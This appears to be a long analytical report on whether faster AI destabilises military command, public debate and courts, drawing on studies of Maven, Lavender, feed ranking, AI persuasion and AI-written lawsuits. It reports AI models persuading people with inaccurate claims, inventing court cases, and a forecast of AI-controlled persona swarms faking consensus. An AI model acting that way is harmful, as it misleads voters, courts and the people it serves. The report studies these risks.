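Maven has since spread well beyond one corps. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it later had roughly 80,000, but this relies on a claim by Palantir, the system's main contractor, that the number of users doubles every six months.

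The US war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, has been a much larger test. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) note in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. Maven therefore combines image recognition with a language model, and the published figures don't separate the effects of the two.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that US forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets in under 100 hours, according to Israel National News' *CENTCOM commander*. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a Washington Institute analysis by a US Air Force officer, reports that the total passed 13,000 within 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day. These official counts don't show how many targets the military had identified correctly.

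Cooper also said AI tools could cut processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Commander Gives Major Update On U.S. War Effort Against Iran* quotes him as saying "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not say how long those decisions took. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax.

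Kahn and colleagues report that Ukraine uses systems called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine data from battlefield sensors and make recommendations, but they don't say how long people take to review them. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in a speech that some drones in that war use computer vision to continue towards a target after losing contact with their operators (MeriTalk, *Caine Urges Joint Force to Adapt Now for Contested, Technology-Driven War*). An operator who has lost contact can't call off the attack, so this last stage is tightly coupled even if a person chose the target.

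### Seconds for each target

The most specific claim about review times concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. It scored almost everyone there from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics of a militant they matched. At one point it had reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people, and intelligence officers put its accuracy at 90 per cent, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify their accounts.

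The journalist Yuval Abraham published these claims in April 2024, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One of them, quoted in Longreads (2024), normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. According to The Washington Times (2024), The Guardian received the same accounts before publication, so its reporting isn't independent confirmation.

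Israel disputes the report. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, the army said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions, but this rule doesn't show how long analysts spent on the examinations. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. Abraham's sources also said that commanders chose not to require officers to check thoroughly why the software had marked someone.

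If 20 seconds per name was typical, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes per name, a team of 20 would have needed less than eight weeks. Some checks, such as who else is in a building, have to wait until just before the strike, but a much longer review of the names would still have been feasible. If the list was 90 per cent accurate, up to 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake, and confirming that they were male would have cleared few of them.

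The official counts for Iran are 2,000 targets in a hundred hours, which leaves about three minutes for each if one person approves them all in turn. If 20 people were reviewing at any moment, each target could have an hour. The time available therefore depends heavily on the number of reviewers, which Central Command has not given alongside its counts of targets. Planners may also have checked many targets before the war began.

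### When the machine is wrong

Even a short review can work if the reviewer notices the machine's mistakes. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that this bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to such suggestions. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received a possibly wrong suggestion, said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

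People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer when given AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent for people who knew somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most background. A little knowledge may make people too trusting of AI. But changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these percentages don't measure automation bias directly. The study's measure of difficulty also combined the time limit with how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the study can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

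Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's suggestion against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in about 8 per cent of cases and the others in about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. Training could explain the gap, but the researchers didn't test this.

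Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. Judging by the number of rounds, the figure seems to include cases where participants had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, so it probably overstates their distrust of the AI.

Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". About half the suggestions in the experiment were wrong, which may also have kept participants unusually alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. Someone checking a system's targets may therefore be less likely to question the next one after seeing it get hundreds right.

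### When waiting helps

Extra time helps a reviewer who can use it to learn something. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

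Petrov was not certain, but he could compare the warning with other evidence, and real missiles would soon have appeared on radar. Nobody knows whether a different report from him would have led to war, since his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

The crews of US Patriot air defence batteries had less information to act on in Iraq in 2003. In two accidents, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile flying towards the battery, and the aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. If the classification had been correct, waiting could have killed the battery's crew. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

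By one widely cited account, commanders responded to the first accident by keeping launchers on standby, which added a step before firing. A battery then detected what looked like a ballistic missile and was ordered to make its launchers ready. Nobody ordered it to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched at the F/A-18. The extra step did not prevent the launch because the crew did not realise that making the launchers ready would start an attack.

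Rejecting a machine's output can also be deadly. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

### Where the saved time went

Faster processing can give commanders more time to look for a second source. Suppose a mobile missile launcher will drive away in 30 minutes. If staff take 25 minutes to process the sighting, the commander has five minutes to decide. Cutting the processing to one minute with AI would leave 29, enough to ask for a recent image of the building next door. AI can also improve the information. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions, although it criticises how Israel's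 army used the technology.

Some benefits of military AI don't involve strikes. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads US Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, according to The Washington Institute. Seck (2026) reported in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that Conley said the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft". Conley was praising his own command's tool, but the benefit is plausible because faster warnings give aircrews more time to avoid threats.

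Most public claims about AI in targeting are about output. According to Probasco, Army leaders hope Maven will help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people share the work, each has 72 seconds per decision.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a similar boast about Iran in an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. He said that planning for about a thousand targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, while one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is a drop from at least 52 hours of work per target to less than two and a half minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he did not say whether other people checked the plans afterwards.

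Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. This resembles Goodhart's law, since it is easier to count targets than to measure progress towards ending a war. Cooper said that US forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days, but Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers almost nine months after the war began.

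These accounts suggest that much of the saved time went into striking more targets. They don't prove it, because the United States also sent more than 50,000 troops, 200 fighter aircraft and two aircraft carriers, and would have struck many targets without AI. A better test would use Maven's records, if they show when each reviewer opened a file and approved a strike. If reviews became longer as processing became faster, reviewers spent at least some of the saved time on judgement.

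### Civilian deaths and wider instability

The clearest evidence of harm concerns individual strikes. A month into the war, Democracy Now! reported that a US strike on a girls' school in Iran had killed more than 170 people, mainly children, and that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that the intelligence was out of date and that former officials blamed people instead of AI. If so, faster processing would only have led to the same mistake sooner, unless it gave someone time to check how old the intelligence was. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics raised this concern about AI targeting at a hearing in Washington six months after the strike.

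AI can also add targets that people would have missed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, identifies the three occupants as farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

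Shabibi also analysed the early use of military AI in Somalia. Civilian harm there increased after AI was introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. But the US military keeps secret which strikes its algorithms assisted. The number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change when the technology does, so the increase alone doesn't show that AI was the cause.

Harm to civilians is different from instability in a military command, where, for example, commanders can no longer stop strikes or track what their units are doing. O'Connor reports that former officials think the systems in Iran largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. That is a reason to look for such failures of command, but it isn't a documented case of one.

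There is even less evidence that AI destabilises relations between states. The Iran war shows how AI can speed up a campaign that leaders have already ordered, but not whether it makes them more likely to start one. A clear case would be a crisis in which one side attacked because of a mistake it had decided too quickly to notice. The false alarm of 1983 came close, but it involved a warning system much older than today's AI, and Petrov had time to doubt the alarm. The public learned about it only in the 1990s, so more recent false alarms may still be secret.

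## Studies of information: does faster, optimised content destabilise public debate?

Much of public debate leaves records that researchers can count, unlike military targeting. On some platforms, researchers have also changed what thousands of volunteers saw and then surveyed their opinions. Elections depend on this debate because losers are more likely to accept a result if both sides roughly agree on the facts. AI could damage the debate if falsehoods spread faster than corrections, ranking software favours posts that provoke people, or language models produce persuasive text faster than anyone can check it.

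### How falsehoods outrun the truth

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied how news stories spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Six fact-checking organisations had judged the stories true, false or mixed. The study covered about 126,000 cascades (unbroken chains of retweets that start from a single tweet) involving about 3 million people. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000.

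Users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a falsehood than a true story, even after adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity and account age. The gap remained when Vosoughi and colleagues used detection software to remove bots, which had sped up true and false stories about equally. False stories also differed more than true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, which may be why people passed them on.

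Bots can still add to the amount of false news. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* found that bots spreading fake news were much more active than bots spreading other news. But bot activity doesn't explain why people were more willing to retweet false news than other news.

The Twitter data provide little evidence about AI, because Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm only in 2016 and users saw posts in chronological order for most of the period. A retweet button and people's taste for surprising news were enough to give falsehoods an advantage.

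Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. When they compared true and false cascades of equal size, nearly all the differences in shape disappeared. False stories seem to spread in much the same way as true ones, but each person is more likely to pass them on.

A small difference of this kind can have a large effect on the size of a cascade. If each share leads to R further shares on average, and R is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − R) people. That is two people when R is 0.5, and almost seven when R is 70 per cent higher, at 0.85.

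False content may also engage the same number of users faster than true content does. *A study on information disorders on social networks (2023)* found that, in Chilean Twitter data from a period of mass protest and the pandemic, false content took two hours to engage 3,000 users, while true content took six. However, that analysis used only replies, which made up a fifth of the interactions.

Fact-checkers choose which rumours to investigate, which could distort such comparisons. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore had three students check 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the results were nearly identical. The paths that stories took are harder to establish, because Twitter credits every reshare to the original poster. Researchers have to infer who saw the story from whom, and *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network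 dynamics (2024)* warns that the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade. Counts of how many people shared a story don't depend on this inference.

Fake stories can be shared more than their debunks and still be rare. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* examined 60 million tweets from the 2017 French presidential election. Fake stories averaged 27 shares each and debunks averaged seven, but links to fake news were shared only 4,888 times in total, about once for every 12,000 tweets. The list of fake stories may have been incomplete, but it would have to have missed a great many for fake news to have been common.

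### What a ranked feed optimises

Most platforms now use learning algorithms to decide which posts each user sees first. The software predicts how likely the user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results. A much simplified version might be

score = 1 × chance of a like + 10 × chance of a reply

Suppose a feed ranks posts by their expected score, counting a like as 1 point and a reply as 10. A user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.15. An insult to her political party has a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.32 and appears first. She might reply only because the post annoyed her. By Goodhart's law, replies may become a worse measure of what she values once the feed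 maximises them.

The largest experiments on ranking took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. The researchers had expected this to reduce polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly in three months.

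The chronological feed also showed people more untrustworthy content on both platforms, so Meta's ranking was reducing their exposure to it, at least in 2020. But on Facebook the ranking showed them more uncivil posts.

Princeton's school of public affairs (SPIA, 2023) describes a companion experiment relevant to how fast content spreads. Cascades grow through resharing, and the experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months. The researchers detected no effect on the users' beliefs or opinions.

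Ranking did have an effect on X (formerly Twitter). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 US users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some had to switch feeds, and others kept the one they already used.

Among people who had used the chronological feed, 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on it considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. Across all questions on policy and current news, switching moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, although about three times as many people took part in that comparison.

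The algorithm promoted conservative content and led users to follow conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after the algorithm was switched off, so it still affected what they saw in their chronological feed. This could also explain Meta's null result, because that experiment only tested switching the algorithm off.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change to feeds. For ten days during the 2024 US campaign, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users. This shifted users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

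| Platform and year | Participants and length | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | More than 20,000 on each, three months | Algorithm off | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | About 23,000, three months | Reshared posts removed | None detected |
| X, 2023 | 1,206, seven weeks | Algorithm on | Opinions on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
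| X, 2023 | 3,759, seven weeks | Algorithm off | None detected |
| X, 2024 | 1,256, ten days | Hostile political posts moved up or down | About 2 points out of 100 in feelings towards the other party |

Part of the difference comes from what each experiment changed. A chronological feed alters many things at once, and on Facebook a drop in incivility could have offset a rise in untrustworthy content, whereas the browser extension changed the position of one kind of post. The results also depend on which outcomes were measured. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on party identity or hostility between parties, and the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

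All these experiments changed the feeds of a few people while everyone else's stayed the same. Politicians and newspapers still wrote for an audience that the algorithm selected. If ranking makes politicians more extreme because extreme posts reach more people, participants with chronological feeds would have seen those politicians too. The experiments can therefore miss ranking's effect on the system as a whole, which matters most for the claim about institutions. Comparing countries or periods could capture this effect, but would make it much harder to rule out other causes.

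### Arguing with a faster opponent

Language models write some of the text in this system as well as ranking it. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, used detection software on about 2.4 million posts. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share it attributed to AI rose from about 2 per cent to almost 40 per cent on the publishing site Medium and the question site Quora, but only from 1.3 to 2.5 per cent on the discussion site Reddit. Detectors make mistakes, and these shares don't measure whether the AI-written posts were true or whether anyone read them.

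Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments on persuasion with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

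| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Members of the public | 4.7 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place.

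The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Length and delay changed together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects, but the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was.

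Accuracy affected persuasion much less. Participants hardly noticed when a larger share of the claims was wrong, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Fact-checkers would never see claims made in a private chat. Even if they did, at ten minutes per claim, checking 37 claims from a 15-minute conversation would take more than six hours.

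When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. If a campaign's AI talked once to a tenth of all voters, average opinion would have moved by about 0.2 points some months later. Repeated conversations might do more, but nobody has tested that. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

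Reaching voters may also be harder than persuading them, since most people won't spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger without being paid. Rival campaigns can also use the same models, which might cancel out the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. A decision by one company could affect every campaign that used its model.

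### A forecast about coordinated personas

A single operator could also use AI to imitate a crowd. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, since published in *Science*, describe "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts would pursue a common goal across several platforms, vary their tone and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Schroeder and colleagues forecast harms, which they call "conditional claims that may materialize", but don't measure any.

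The main harm they foresee is a false impression of agreement. Someone who sees 20 accounts share a view may think 20 people hold it independently, but if one operator runs 15 of the accounts, there are at most six independent opinions. Platforms usually detect such campaigns because the accounts behave too similarly, so accounts with more varied behaviour would be harder to find. The attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can work towards one goal, though those agents didn't have to win anyone's trust.

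Evidence from past operations is less alarming. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the cost and slowness of human labour limited such campaigns, and that AI removes this limit. If the campaigns were limited instead by low demand for their content, cheaper production would change much less.

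Schroeder and colleagues also describe forces that could reduce the harm. People who distrust what they see online may return to professional journalism, and platforms would lose money if fake accounts drove users away.

### Who sees falsehoods

Sceptics think demand is the main limit on how far misinformation spreads. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that falsehoods were already plentiful and easy to produce before generative AI, so a larger supply won't reach many more readers. Someone who reads 200 posts a day will still read about 200 if the number of posts online increases tenfold.

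Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, add that exposure to misinformation is concentrated in a small group of people who already seek it out. Research on Twitter supports this. *An Information Diffusion Approach to Rumor Propagation and Identification on Twitter (2020)* cites a study by Grinberg and colleagues, which found that seven sources accounted for more than half of exposures to fake news during the 2016 US election. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed more than 660,000 registered US voters in 2020. About 0.3 per cent of them shared 80 per cent of the fake news, apparently by retweeting persistently and manually.

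Concentration limits the effect on average opinion, but small groups can still disrupt institutions. On 6 January 2021, a few thousand people who falsely believed the election had been stolen stormed the US Capitol and interrupted the confirmation of the result for several hours. Congress finished the count that night. A group of that size would barely change the average attitudes measured in an experiment, whatever had led its members to their belief. The sceptics' evidence is therefore stronger on public opinion than on rare disruptions.

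### What a destabilised election would look like

An election works if people can vote on schedule, officials count the votes correctly, and the winner takes office. A shift in opinion doesn't break any of these conditions, even if AI caused it, because campaigns are partly meant to change minds. Evidence that AI destabilises elections would be an election in which AI-made or AI-ranked content helped to break one of the conditions.

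Many people feared such failures in 2024. Schroeder and colleagues report that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) appeared in that year's campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Those elections still produced results and governments, as the sceptics had expected.

Romania came closer to institutional failure. In December 2024, its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election two days before the run-off, after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner. The court cited unlawful, non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI, and undeclared campaign funding. Romanians voted again in May 2025. The losing candidate asked the court to annul that result too, but it refused and the winner took office.

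Judged by whether voting took place on schedule, this was a failure, followed by recovery about five months later. But the court's response to the TikTok campaign stopped the election, and nobody has established how many votes the campaign itself changed. Schroeder and colleagues warn of this kind of damage, in which suspicion of manipulation makes people more willing to accept postponed elections or rejected results. A court may let a stolen result stand if it ignores real manipulation, but reacting too readily gives every losing side a reason to demand a rerun.

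Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations have since begun using AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. One of these reports is a case study by the company Convos of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. They also cite research on how people on X used the chatbot Grok in political discussions during Portugal's 2025 elections. These sources show that AI has become part of campaigning, but not that it changed a result or disrupted a count.

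In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) tracked approval of governments as fast mobile internet gradually spread across 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Approval fell as access improved, but only where the internet was uncensored. The study concerns internet access rather than AI, and it predates the widespread use of generative AI.

Lower trust isn't necessarily harmful either. In the same study, news of real corruption affected opinion more in places with fast mobile internet, so some people lost confidence in their government for good reason. Researchers could distinguish justified doubt from harm by comparing what voters believe about an election with independent audits of the count. If audits kept confirming the results while fewer voters accepted them, and acceptance fell most where people saw the most AI-made claims of fraud, that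 would be evidence that AI was undermining justified trust in elections.

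## Institutional records: courts, journals and public bodies under AI-made volume

A court has to deal with every lawsuit it receives, whereas social media users can ignore most of what AI adds to their feeds. Journals, software projects and government agencies also invite strangers to send documents that somebody has to check. AI makes these documents much easier to write, but checking them still takes human time.

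### Why a small rise can mean a long wait

Suppose an office can check μ cases a day and receives λ a day on average. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, the office handles them one at a time, and some take longer than others. The average number of days a case spends in the office, including the check itself, is then

1/(μ − λ)

The table applies this to an office that can check 100 cases in an eight-hour day. The last column shows how long the office needs to clear a single surge of 100 extra cases.

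| Arrivals a day | Average time in the office | Time to clear the surge |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 minutes | 5 days |
| 90 | 48 minutes | 10 days |
| 95 | 96 minutes | 20 days |
| 99 | 1 day | 100 days |

A rise from 80 to 95 arrivals is less than a fifth, but it quadruples the time each arrival typically spends in the office. At 100 arrivals or more, the wait grows without limit. Staff need quiet periods to catch up after busy ones, and the rise to 95 cuts this slack from 20 per cent of their time to 5. The office also becomes more fragile, because the same surge takes four times as long to clear.

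AI can lengthen the wait without adding cases, by making each one take longer to check. If each check takes 10 per cent longer, the office can handle only about 91 cases a day instead of 100, and with 80 arriving each day, the average time a case spends there nearly doubles.

The formula leaves out how institutions respond. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received five times its usual number of submissions and temporarily stopped accepting them, as Shah and Levy (2026) recount in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. A magazine can also hire more editors, but US federal courts can't turn cases away wholesale, and only Congress can add judges.

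### Lawsuits without lawyers

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in those courts, excluding cases brought by prisoners. Between the 2005 and 2022 financial years, an average of 23,210 cases a year involved someone without a lawyer. The number reached 41,490 in 2025, and nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers. The growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is much of the work, with very little in patent cases.

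Cases also generated more paperwork. In their first 180 days, cases with a self-represented party produced 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) in the second quarter of 2025, up from 16.9 before AI. In cases with lawyers on both sides, the number rose from 18.2 to 22.5.

However, cases did not take longer. The proportion of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days stayed within its pre-pandemic range. The queue formula would have predicted a delay, because the total number of civil cases in 2025 was 14.4 per cent above its earlier average, and a rise of that size more than doubles the time per case in an office running at 80 per cent of capacity. Lawsuits may be less sensitive to volume because much of the time they take is spent waiting for the parties rather than for a judge. Judges may also be spending less time on each filing, which these records don't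 measure.

The federal courts had therefore not failed by the standard of timely rulings, at least for cases filed up to mid-2025. Cases filed later had not had 180 days to finish when the data ended. Shah's gloomier forecast, reported in Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*, goes beyond what he and Levy measured.

Shah and Levy ran detection software on 200 complaints from each year to find out how many contained AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, then 1 per cent in 2023, 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in early 2026. These figures don't show how much of the extra load AI caused, because some of the plaintiffs would have sued anyway. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise.

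Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations, including household debt and weaker federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law since early 2025. Debt fits poorly because people who fall behind on payments usually get sued, so it should have increased the number of self-represented defendants, which fell slightly. Weaker enforcement could explain part of the jump in 2025 but not the rise in 2024. Georgetown Law also objects that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite for their detector didn't include legal text. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which partly answers this objection, but lawyers wrote most of those complaints, so it may make more mistakes with self-represented people.

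*The New Pro Se* (2026), which used a different detection method, attributes a net 13.9 per cent of recent self-represented complaints to AI, not counting complaints on standard forms. Judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. If AI accounts for so few complaints, this difference raises the overall dismissal rate by only about one percentage point, so Shah and Levy could easily have missed it in their averages.

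State courts, which handle over 90 per cent of US civil cases, may be under more pressure. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in 72 per cent of complaints filed this year by people without lawyers in Santa Clara County, California, and in 34 per cent of those filed by lawyers, according to Law360's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts*. However, AI detectors can disagree widely, and KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* notes that they struggle with legal vocabulary and standard phrases.

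A backlog at one institution can also add to another's workload. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that self-represented cases in the federal district of Vermont rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in the 2024 financial year. Nearly all the growth came from immigrants asking the court to make the immigration service process their stalled applications. Online guides recommended drafting the complaint with Microsoft's AI assistant and filing in Vermont because its court was considered fast. A court that clears its queue quickly may therefore attract more cases.

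Some judges have responded by limiting access to the courts. A Minnesota man whose handwritten lawsuit had failed returned three months later with a typed complaint and 50 further filings, written with the help of ChatGPT and Claude. Clerks had to process every one before the judge dismissed the case again and ordered that any more be "shredded without any additional notice", according to Thubron in *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*.

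### Cases that never existed

Language models sometimes invent court decisions that support an argument. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a database of rulings that address these inventions. It contained about 712 rulings at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The database grew by about five entries a day in 2026, compared with fewer than two a day in 2025. But the pace hardly changed between spring and autumn, and some additions may be older rulings.

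In most of the database's entries, the court inferred AI use from the invented cases themselves. Such rulings are a tiny part of the courts' work. The database listed 1,492 from the United States, where the federal courts alone received roughly 250,000 civil cases in 2025, not counting prisoners' cases. The larger problem is that judges and opposing lawyers can no longer assume that a neatly formatted citation is real.

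Courts have mostly responded with warnings to self-represented people and fines for lawyers. In April 2026 Alabama's Supreme Court ordered a lawyer to pay $17,200 and restricted his future filings. Weak arguments based on real cases can take longer to deal with, because looking up the citation doesn't expose them. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* that three Florida judges rebuked a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments".

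### Bug reports and research papers

Volunteers and small teams maintain much of the world's software, including curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In 2019 curl began paying people who reported security flaws. The scheme led to 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in rewards before it ended on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, blames an "explosion in AI slop reports", along with worse human-written reports and a growing number of reporters acting in bad faith.

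The share of reports that described a real flaw fell from more than 15 per cent to below 5 per cent in 2025, so the maintainers had to read more than 20 reports to find one real flaw, instead of fewer than seven. They used their own judgement to identify which reports came from AI, so nobody knows how much of the decline AI caused. Other projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no meaningful rise in reports. People reporting flaws in those projects also had easy access to AI text, so that access can't be the whole explanation.

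The project removed an incentive to submit reports but still accepts them. Stenberg rejected a fee for submitting reports partly because it would also deter people with genuine findings. Proposed changes to curl's code have caused much less trouble, because about 200 automatic checks run on them before a person looks at them. A program can test whether code works, but no similar test can settle whether a report describes a serious danger.

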